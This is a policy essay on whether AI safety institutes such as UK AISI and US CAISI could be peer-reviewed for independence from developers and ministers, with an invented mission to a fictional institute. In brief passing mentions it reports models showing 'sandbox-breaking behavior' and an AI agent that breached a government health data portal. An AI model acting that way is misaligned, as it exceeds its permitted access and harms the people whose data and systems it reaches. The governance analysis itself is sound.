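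Developers also publish test results in the "system cards" that accompany new models. Transformer found that the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities discovered by AISI and none by CAISI. CAISI may have found fewer because it has less money, or it may have reported them through other channels. A company writes its own card and can leave findings out, so a reviewer would want to compare the card with everything the institute told the company.

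### When the pressure comes from the government

CAISI's most visible troubles in 2026 came from politicians. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, which the administration was feuding with. The press attributed his removal to hostility to that one company, though a government might reasonably worry about any director who came straight from a developer.

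Then, in June, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out a new executive order. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, relied on unnamed sources for this. Some officials thought Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over testing. The White House had also told CAISI to take down its announcement about working with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

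The Associated Press report that CAISI "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad if taken to mean that all publication stopped. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on a Chinese model, is dated 8 July, and NIST (2026) released the findings on 17 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on another Chinese model, followed on 23 July. By mid-November NIST was also listing new CAISI guidance on preparing for incidents when training and testing AI.

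Both assessments concerned Chinese companies. In the one on Kimi K3, the institutes reported that the model's safeguards had not prevented it from attempting cyber attacks. They tested the American models with safeguards switched off, to measure their full ability. That was a sensible way to compare abilities, but it meant that they published a criticism of the Chinese developer's safeguards and no comparable verdict on how well the American ones worked.

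This imbalance has an innocent explanation too. Kimi's maker planned to let anyone download the model, and assessing "adversary" systems is one of CAISI's official tasks. The pattern also predates the June order. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, in April, and the last joint British and American report on an American model dates from December 2024. The order may have changed the published record less than one would think from the headlines, though what CAISI would have published without it is unknown.

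Chris Fall, who replaced Burns as CAISI's director, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In August members of Congress began asking why the assessments had stopped. Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that by November the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that findings would be toned down to please the industry, while others thought the arrangement might bring the centre more influence and money.

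These events look mostly like political control, where ministers or officials use an institute for their own ends, rather than capture by developers. The companies were not pushing in the same direction as the June order. OpenAI publicly asked for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities, perhaps out of public spirit, or perhaps because it preferred a civilian tester it already knew to security agencies that might delay its releases. Burns's removal also hurt a developer.

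Developers can still influence decisions through the politicians who control an institute. Transformer describes the decision to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable as a contest among people with influence over the president, including several business leaders. CAISI had apparently tested the model days earlier, but its results seem to have had little influence. A company that can persuade the White House does not need to persuade the tester. Firms have long complained to ministers to get around regulators, as when Irish banks went over the heads of junior supervisors.

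A reviewer could distinguish political control from developer influence by asking who gave an order, who requested it, and which companies gained. An order that suppresses reports on every company after a quarrel between officials suggests political control, while an order that follows one company's complaint and delays only the report on that company suggests developer influence. Answering these questions requires emails and meeting records, which no visiting team has yet obtained from Washington.

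Britain has had no comparable public quarrel, but AISI's links with government are close. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, has also advised the prime minister on AI since August 2025. Adam Beaumont, who took over as interim director that autumn, came from the intelligence agency GCHQ, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. These links help AISI's warnings reach people who can act on them, and GCHQ is not an AI developer. But the government also wants AI companies to invest in Britain, so a finding that embarrassed a potential investor would be a good test of AISI's independence from ministers.

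Some members of Congress want to protect CAISI by law. In July, Transformer reported that the AI Security and Innovation Act would write its role into statute, raise its authorised funding to $20 million and commission a study on moving it out of NIST. A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million and have CAISI license the private firms that audit AI models. A statute would make the centre harder to sideline, but licensing would give industry a stronger reason to capture it, since auditors and their clients would gain from favourable decisions.

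### The missing benchmark

A reviewer with all this evidence would still need a standard to compare it with, and there doesn't seem to be an international one for government bodies that test AI. The Network's published practices concern measurement. The EU's AI Act requires national authorities to act independently and impartially, and the experts on its scientific panel to be independent of AI companies, but those rules do not bind institutes in London or Washington. The ISO standard for laboratories covers impartiality towards clients and was not written to stop a minister from dismissing a director.

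Nuclear and banking standards would fill much of the gap, and several of their clauses need little rewriting:

- The IAEA's GSR Part 1 says governments must not give a regulator duties that conflict with its responsibility for safety. CAISI's task of guarding American technology against foreign regulation would be hard to defend under this clause.
- GSR Part 1's rule on functional separation would carry over too. Both testers sit in departments that promote the AI industry, as NISA sat in METI, and the AI Office has a similar problem because the Commission promotes European AI.
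- The Basel Core Principles call for a minimum term for the head of a supervisor, removal only for reasons set out in law or for incapacity or misconduct, and public disclosure of the reason. Burns's four days would fail on the first point, and no published reason is on record.
- The Basel principles require rules on staff conflicts of interest, with penalties for breaking them. An AI version should name shares in developers, job negotiations and work on a former employer's models.
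- Both standards require enough money and skilled staff. The Basel principles add that the way a supervisor gets its money must not undermine its autonomy, which could cover free computing and model access.

Other clauses would not transfer. Rules on licensing, inspections and penalties depend on legal powers that the testers lack, although these rules suit the AI Office quite well. Banking supervisors also keep most findings about individual banks secret, partly to prevent panic. An AI institute has good reason to withhold instructions for an attack, but much less reason to hide a model's poor performance.

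The largest gap in the old standards concerns the agreement between the tester and the company. A nuclear inspector does not normally need a reactor operator's consent to examine a valve, whereas AISI and CAISI need developers' consent for early access to the most advanced closed models. A benchmark for them would therefore need a new clause giving the institute the final decision on its tests and reports. The developer would have a fixed time to correct errors and ask for dangerous details to be removed. If it refused access or released the model early, the institute could tell the public.

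## Would states that host frontier developers let others review their institutes?

A standard on independence is useful only if governments let foreign reviewers apply it. Most frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, are American, and their main rivals are Chinese. Reviewers would therefore need cooperation from states that see these companies as national assets. In the autumn of 2026, Britain learned how much its institute, UK AISI, depended on one of those states.

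### How Britain lost early access and got it back

A warning had come in June, when the US government put export controls on two versions of a new Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to keep foreign nationals from using them but could not check nationality, so it cut off everyone. The controls ended on 30 June. AISI had access to both versions before their release, a minister told the House of Lords, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Even so, a House of Commons committee warned in July that Britain "may not be able to count even on its allies", as Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) reports.

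On 1 September Anthropic released the next version, Mythos 5.1, only to a set of American organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that AISI had never previously missed testing an Anthropic model before release. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that nobody outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

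On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, whose head had reportedly helped stop CAISI, the American institute, from publishing its assessments in June. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

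*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) gives the official explanation that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. A senior official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies".

A government has good reason to check its own networks first, because a model that can find unknown flaws in software is a danger to anyone who has not yet fixed them. But the policy may not have been as settled as the official claimed, since AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, though US agencies may have finished with that model by then. British officials quoted by the *Financial Times* instead saw the loss of Mythos 5.1 as part of a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

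Anthropic appeared to comply with the request. It said it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad as quickly as possible. OpenAI declined to comment, and there is no public evidence that it withheld a model from AISI. Both companies work with AISI voluntarily, so refusing it a model would not have broken British law, but defying the White House could have hurt them.

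On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the next day that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, say that access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between the two newspaper reports. Neither government has published the dates of the request or the reversal. By 11 October, Mythos 5.1 had been out for almost six weeks. The Indian Express notes that ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access to anything beyond that model.

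The arrangement has held so far. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that AISI tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released it in November. OpenAI says AISI also tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini*. When Bloomberg asked how long access would last, Narayan was confident about the latest models but said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

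### What a host state controls

Any government under review can forbid its officials to speak freely or choose which files the reviewers read. A state that hosts frontier developers can also keep new models from the reviewers' own institutes, a form of leverage that bank supervisors and nuclear regulators don't have over their reviewers.

Suppose a British expert joins a team reviewing CAISI and learns that a developer persuaded it to delay an embarrassing result. If she reports this, the White House might ask companies to hold models back from AISI, as it did in September. She would be aware of that risk without anyone threatening her.

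Drawing reviewers by lot makes revenge between two regulators less likely, but it would not help the British expert. The US government could still withhold models from AISI, whoever was due to review CAISI next.

By contrast, reviewers could be blunt about Kenya's institute, since Kenya has no frontier models to withhold. The Network, whose members include the British, Kenyan and American institutes, could end up being strictest with members that have few developers capable of capturing them. Smaller members might then complain that the reviews spare powerful countries, as critics say FATF's grey list does.

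AISI would be in a particularly awkward position. It took over as the Network's coordinator in December 2025, as a minister explained in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), so it would be an obvious choice to organise any joint review. Other governments also depend on its evaluations, according to CEPA, an American think tank on European affairs. If AISI lost access to American models after a harsh review of CAISI, those governments would lose information too.

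The United States cannot withhold all access to models. The EU's AI Office can legally demand access to models offered in Europe, and anyone can test a model that is available to download. But AISI's early tests of closed models, which matter most before a release, still depend on goodwill.

### Would other countries be tougher?

The case for foreign reviewers is that states without frontier developers have less reason to protect them, because those states receive fewer of the jobs and taxes but share the danger. In September 2026, Australian officials disclosed that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal in June and gained access to files, according to CNA. An Australian reviewer would have good reason to ask whether CAISI was testing such agents properly. Similarly, the foreign regulators who examined the Boeing 737 MAX came from countries whose passengers flew on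 it.

AISI has also kept publishing unwelcome results. On 1 December it announced that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into "Zero Energy", a simulated company network that had taken five months to design, build and secure. AISI had expected the test to last much longer. This is encouraging, but OpenAI may not have minded the publicity about its models' capabilities, and the report concerned a company's product rather than another government's institute. Public criticism of CAISI by AISI would be stronger evidence that it could review an American institute honestly, but there seems to be no example so far.

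States without a leading developer can have other industries to protect. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to depend less on early access and do more to build up British companies that test and certify AI, a sector they value at more than £1 billion a year. AISI might then criticise Washington more freely, but it would also have an industry to promote, a conflict of interest that nuclear standards try to prevent among regulators. Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that ministers would first have to decide to widen AISI's mandate.

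Host states might refuse a review altogether. The FAA needed other countries to trust its certificates, but companies abroad can buy American AI models without any certificate from CAISI, so the US government has less to gain by inviting reviewers. Business Standard reports that President Trump has also dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme". A review of CAISI would probably attract the same complaint, even though it would not be regulation.

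Britain has more reason to volunteer. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), its prime minister, Andy Burnham, presents the country as an honest broker on AI and has promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. A favourable report on AISI from independent foreign reviewers would support Britain's claim to be an honest broker.

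However, AISI has not always made time even for its own parliament. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained that AISI took almost two months to answer a Commons committee's request to meet, then offered a date when members would be away. This may only have been poor scheduling by a busy office, but a foreign review team would need much more of its staff's time than one meeting would.

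### What a reviewer could not see

A host state that welcomed a review would still need to keep some information secret. CAISI's June 2025 mandate was to lead unclassified evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and to work with the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies on evaluations more broadly. In November 2024, its predecessor had set up a task force called TRAINS to work with those two departments, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health on testing AI for threats to national security.

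Some American tests take place in classified settings. In 2024, for example, the agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons tested in a top-secret environment whether an Anthropic model would reveal dangerous nuclear information. The public knows that the test happened but not what the questions were or how the model answered. A foreign reviewer would be unlikely to see the following:

- questions and answers that could help someone build a weapon
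- flaws in software that its maker has not yet fixed
- intelligence about what hostile groups are trying to do with AI
- messages between the institute and the security agencies about any of these.

Officials who know these secrets could not discuss them with her in a private interview either, so interviewing more people would not fill the gaps.

According to Anthropic's account of the June dispute, the company promised US agencies more early access as part of the settlement, along with technical staff to work alongside government testers and a "significant compute allocation" to support tests and research. All of this could improve the tests, but borrowed staff and free computing are also among the signs of possible capture. If the work were classified, a reviewer might be unable to check either.

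Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested its safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI does not seem to have published a report on those tests, so the public knows of its verdict only through Anthropic's account. At the time, the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, was handling the restrictions on the same models. In late June, it told Anthropic that a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers could use Mythos 5 again, according to Fortune (2026). The researchers may have been right about the safeguards, but a reviewer would still want to read their results and ask whether anyone at the department or Anthropic had wanted a particular answer.

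AISI works closely with security agencies too. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, helped to review the security design of Zero Energy. AISI still published the time and cost of the attacks. It also disclosed that it had switched off the models' safeguards, that no human defenders had taken part, and that a faulty router setting had given the models an easier start than intended. Working with an intelligence agency therefore does not rule out candour, though outsiders cannot tell what AISI left out of the report.

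Justified secrecy can still hide capture. If an institute found a way past a model's safeguards against biological weapons, it would be right to classify the method. But the same file might contain an email from the developer asking the institute to hold the finding until after the launch, and that email would be hidden too.

Similarly, in the BAE case, the fear for national security may have been genuine, but the OECD's examiners would have known much less about ministers' worries over the fighter order if campaigners had not gone to court.

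### How nuclear security reviewers keep secrets

Nuclear security faces a similar problem, because a published list of a power station's weaknesses would help anyone planning to attack it. Since the mid-1990s, the IAEA has offered a separate review of security, the International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS). Its teams examine how a country protects nuclear material and civil nuclear sites against theft and sabotage, and they have carried out more than 100 missions.

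As with an IRRS mission, the government must ask for the visit and agree its scope. The foreign experts study the country's laws, interview officials and usually inspect the fences, guards and alarms at one or more sites. They compare what they find with IAEA guidance and the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material. Under the amended treaty, governments should take steps to ensure "effective independence" between the authority in charge of nuclear security and any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. An IPPAS team can therefore raise part of the question of capture, even though its main concern is theft and sabotage.

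The team members promise to keep what they learn confidential. The host decides which sensitive documents and areas to show them, and can let them read a plan on site without taking a copy. Their report goes to the host government, and the IAEA does not publish it. The agency normally issues only a short announcement of the mission's dates, site and broad conclusions. Governments may release more, and Canada published a version of the report on its 2015 mission.

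The United States invited an IPPAS team in 2013. The team reviewed how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission oversaw security and visited a research reactor in Maryland. The reactor belongs to NIST, which now houses CAISI. Afterwards the IAEA announced that security in the American civil nuclear industry was robust, but readers could not check the evidence.

IPPAS shows that governments will let foreigners examine closely guarded sites if they trust the reviewers to keep the findings confidential. It would probably be easier to persuade Washington to accept a confidential review of CAISI than a public one. But confidentiality is less of a drawback when the aim is preventing theft, because the host and its reviewers share that aim. If a government is content with a captured institute, a confidential report reaches only people who already tolerate the problem. It might still help a worried official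 at the institute who needs an outside opinion to show a superior.

### Where China stands

China has a growing group of capable developers, but it was not among the Network's ten founding members, and there seems to be no public record of it asking to join or of the members inviting it. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) includes China among the countries that have formed institutes similar to AISI. China's nearest equivalent, the China AI Safety and Development Association, was launched in February 2025 as a group of existing universities, laboratories and research bodies. A reviewer would first have to work out which of them tests models for the government.

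China takes part in wider discussions on AI. It signed the declaration at Britain's first AI safety summit in 2023, and in July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai. But it may not want to join a network whose American member is officially tasked with assessing "adversary" AI systems, and whose British and American members have jointly published criticism of a Chinese model.

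American officials could easily object, with some truth, that a review covering CAISI but no Chinese body embarrassed one side in a technological race and left the other alone. Foreigners can download and test many Chinese models, but they know little about how Chinese testers deal with the companies that make them. The best American models are closed, but journalists and members of Congress have uncovered a fair amount about CAISI.

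The announced subjects of talks between the United States and China have not included how either country's testers deal with its developers. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. After President Trump met Xi in September 2026, the US government announced a channel for dealing with AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on advanced AI, according to Axios.

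China has accepted foreign reviewers in a sensitive field before. In 2017 it invited an IPPAS team, which reviewed its nuclear security rules and visited the Fangchenggang power station.

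## What would a peer review of an AI safety institute look like?

A government that wanted foreign experts to review its AI safety institute would have no procedure to follow. There seems to be no published proposal for reviewers to examine whether an institute is independent of developers and ministers, but a review could borrow from several proposals that come close.

### What existing proposals would check

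*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies or models. To earn a certificate, a country would write international safety standards into its law and show that it could enforce them. Assessors would probably also check results, as FATF's do. Other countries would refuse to import products that relied on AI from an uncertified country, and could refuse to sell that country specialised chips.

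One clever option in the proposal is to have every certified country put the trade bans in its own law, so that punishment would follow unless governments acted together to stop it. This would help because governments are often slow to punish a country that breaks an agreement, since each hopes that others will bear the cost. Trager and colleagues accept that the arrangement could weaken or even end if a few large markets left.

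Assessors under this scheme might well notice a captured regulator, since it would have little enforcement to show them. But they would be testing whether the country enforced its rules, and would not need to ask who had discouraged enforcement. The scheme also assumes a regulator that licenses developers, large models and data centres. AISI and CAISI license nobody, so the assessors would have little reason to visit them.

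Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes building an agency out of the Network to monitor national AI rules. Only countries with certified rules could import the most advanced chips. Belfield treats the institutes as independent auditors whose findings would help check companies' claims, but a reviewer looking for capture would have to test that independence first. His agency would also promote frontier AI, so critics could suspect it of the same conflict of interest as the IAEA.

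Other proposals concern the Network itself. Three appeared in late 2024, just before its first meeting:

- Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, would give full membership to countries with established institutes. Companies could only be observers, and might have no place in a group that set the Network's priorities.
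- CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from a Washington think tank, suggests that applicants prove their expertise and capacity. Members that contributed more would have more say, which would favour the American and British institutes. Microsoft, itself a developer, funded the report.
- The Future Society, a non-profit group, warns of industry capture in *Safer together* and wants civil society to have a place in the Network.

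A month later, *AISIs’ Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) summarised an Oxford workshop on what institutes could do, such as evaluating models and developing standards.

Adan and colleagues acknowledge that critics already think some institutes are too close to companies. Their proposed safeguards would limit companies' influence over the Network's meetings, but a captured institute would still be a full member.

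Two proposals are more useful for a reviewer, although neither is about institutes. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes that a small panel read AI laboratories' and investment funds' answers about who controls them and judge whether those answers hold up. It tests the panel's own independence by who can remove a member and who pays them. A reviewer could ask the same two questions about an institute's director. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors of AI companies disclose their financial relationships and observe a cooling-off period when they move between industry and auditing, in either direction.

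A rating compiled from outside would be cheaper than a visit. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses public searches to help grade countries from S down to D on matters such as their rules for AI agents. Such a rating does not require a government's agreement, but public searches would miss an unpublished draft.

### A mission to an invented institute

The mission below is an illustration, with an invented country, companies and figures. Arvania's institute has 60 staff and has published 24 test reports in two years. It has also carried out five classified tests. Alder, a developer headquartered in Arvania, and Cedar, a foreign developer, both give the institute early access to their models by agreement.

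Arvania's technology minister invites the Network to review the institute because she wants other countries to trust the institute's results. She settles the awkward questions in her invitation letter, before anyone knows what the team will find. The letter names the benchmark, lets the team choose files and interviewees, sets a publication date and promises a return visit after 18 months.

The institute then assesses itself and must support each answer with a case. When asked whether a company has ever objected to a finding, it must list every objection and what happened next. It reports that no company can veto publication.

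The team has seven members. Two of them test models at other institutes, and the other five are a bank supervisor, a nuclear regulator, a government auditor, a lawyer and a chair from outside the Network. Arvania can reject a reviewer only by naming a conflict of interest. Nobody who holds shares in a developer may join, and a reviewer who worked for Alder or Cedar in the past three years may not read that company's files.

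For the documents, the team adapts an idea from *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025), which argues that the UK and US institutes should share some kinds of information with the Network, withhold others and decide the rest case by case. Arvania hands over its agreements with developers, its test plans and its staff's declarations of interest, but withholds attack instructions and details of how the models work. Reviewers read draft reports and company emails on site, with dangerous passages blacked out.

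The team next uses a computer to compare the drafts of all 24 reports with the published versions, then reads the full file wherever a finding changed and nobody recorded a technical reason. It compares all 24 because a random sample could miss unjustified changes. If three reports had lost a finding for no good reason, a sample of six would miss all three about 40% of the time, and a sample of twelve would do so about 11% of the time.

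The reviewers also interview 20 current and former staff in private, away from the office. They draw half the names by lot so that colleagues cannot tell who asked to speak. Outsiders have six weeks to send in evidence. Cedar complains that Alder gets easier treatment. Cedar has an obvious interest in saying so, but it supplies dates the team can check.

The team finds four problems:

- Alder's agreement has an annex that requires its written consent before the institute publishes anything. The official who completed the self-assessment had never seen the annex.
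- The institute typically publishes its reports on Alder's models 71 days after release, and those on Cedar's after 12. The difference remains when the team compares only similar tests.
- In one draft, a model's safeguards failed in 9 of 40 attempts. The published report says that they "could be strengthened further". The file contains Alder's request for the change and no technical reason for it.
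- Staff have to declare a new job only once they have accepted it. One tester applied to Alder while she was testing its model.

Arvania has three weeks to correct errors and mark secret material, but the review team decides the final text. The Network publishes the report with the government's reply and the number of passages removed. When two reviewers return 18 months later, the veto is gone and staff must declare job applications. Reports on Alder still come out later than those on Cedar.

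### What the team would miss

The team found these problems because each had left a written trace, but it would probably miss an outlook that its own members shared with the institute's staff. Suppose the institute's senior staff and the team's two model testers all regard emotional dependence on chatbots as a minor problem. The institute has never tested for it, and no email shows a developer asking the institute not to. The bank supervisor might ask why it hasn't been tested, but only if she thought of the subject.

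Informal pressure is just as hard to find. The minister's adviser tells the institute's director over lunch that Alder is deciding where to build a data centre, and the director postpones a test. Unless one of them mentions the conversation in an interview, the reviewers will see no reason for the delay except a crowded timetable.

The team learns only that there were five classified tests and when they took place. It can say this in its report, so that readers at least know how much of the institute's work no outsider has examined.

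### Cost and the shortage of reviewers

A peer review of an AI safety institute would cost about $550,000, though this is a rough estimate because no mission of this kind exists. Seven reviewers working 30 days each would spend 210 person-days on it. Organisers might spend another 120 and the institute's own staff 150, for a total of 480. At an assumed $1,000 per person-day, that work would cost $480,000, and travel and secure rooms would add $70,000.

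CSIS found in 2024 that most institutes had budgets of around $10 million a year, and that the more established ones had about 20 to 30 staff. For an institute of that size, a review every five years would cost about 1% of its budget. The 150 days of staff time would be harder to spare, because much of it would come from the few people who run the tests.

Finding reviewers may be harder than funding the review. Many people who can judge a model test learned how at a developer. Within 81 days of its founding, Britain's institute had hired people with more than 50 years' combined experience at frontier laboratories, according to CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained*. A rule barring anyone who had ever worked for a developer would exclude many of the best candidates.

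Most of a review does not require skill in testing models. A bank supervisor can spot a publication veto, and an auditor can compare dates. AISI lists ten members of the Network, so reviewing each one every five years with two model testers per team would require only four testers a year. Reviewers from other fields would also be less likely to share the institute's outlook, though they might accept a poor technical excuse if the two testers did.

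### Three ways to organise reviews

Arvania's minister was unusually generous. The table compares three arrangements by the five conditions, on the assumption that most governments would offer less.

| Condition | Voluntary review among members | Review by a permanent secretariat | Independence as a condition of membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| A standard on independence | The host can narrow it in the invitation | The same for every member | The same for every member, but perhaps low enough for all current members to pass |
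| Access to evidence | Good if the host is willing | Good if members grant it in advance | Mostly documents that the applicant chooses |
| Reviewers with reason to speak plainly | Weak, since they expect a return visit or need the host's models | Better, unless a few members control the staff's budget | Weak if members vote on a powerful colleague |
| Publication | The host decides | Automatic if the rules require it | The decision is public, but the reasons may not be |
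| A consequence | Embarrassment | A fixed return visit and a public list of unmet recommendations | Loss of membership, if membership is worth having |

A permanent secretariat looks best for finding capture, but its effectiveness would depend largely on who runs it. Adan and colleagues suggest a small secretariat with permanent places for the most developed institutes, probably the British and American ones. That may suit joint research, but in a peer review it would give two of the institutes that most need scrutiny control over the reviewers.

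The Future Society also considers a secretariat that rotates among members, or one based in an organisation such as the OECD or the UN. A rotating secretariat might lose track of what the last review recommended. The OECD has long experience of peer review and could share the cost among governments according to their wealth, but *Safer together* warns that such bodies can be slow and may focus less on the most advanced AI.

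Making independence a condition of membership would have little effect today, because an excluded institute could still test models under its own agreements. Membership would matter more if members accepted one another's test results, as The Future Society suggests, since developers could then avoid repeated tests. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical equipment, already organises peer reviews among the bodies that check products and forbids countries to repeat their tests, according to Trager and colleagues. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) proposes that the existing accreditation networks for laboratories and certifiers extend their mutual recognition to AI.

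Mutual recognition would give members a good reason to check each other, but it would also make capture more rewarding. A developer that won over one lenient institute could use that institute's verdict with every other member. Members would need to complete their reviews before accepting each other's results.

### Is it too early, too risky or too reassuring?

In 2024 most of the institutes were months old, and Kenya and Australia had not said whether they would create one. Reviewing an institute that has tested nothing would waste time, but AISI has tested dozens of models, which gives reviewers enough to examine. At younger institutes, a reviewer could spend a few days reading the draft agreements with developers and the rules on outside jobs. A developer's veto is easier to remove before the company signs the agreement than after it has come to rely on the veto.

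A more serious worry is that the United States might leave the Network if others insisted on reviewing its institute. The remaining members could lose joint tests and perhaps early access to American models, and gain only a report that Washington would ignore. This is a strong argument against making independence a condition of membership now, but a weaker one against voluntary reviews, which could begin with Britain or another willing member and leave joint testing unchanged. The panel in *Who Can Say No?* would close after two years if no laboratory or fund had taken part, and would announce the reason. A trial of institute reviews could have the same rule, so the public would at least know if nobody had volunteered.

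A favourable report could also make it harder for doubters to be heard, as the IMF's did in Ireland. The best protection is to give no overall verdict. Arvania's reviewers could write that they had compared 24 reports, found one softened without a technical reason and seen none of the classified work. They would not write that the institute was independent. The report could also carry an expiry date and list every document the government refused to show. A minister might still announce that the institute had passed, but a journalist could ask her about the list.
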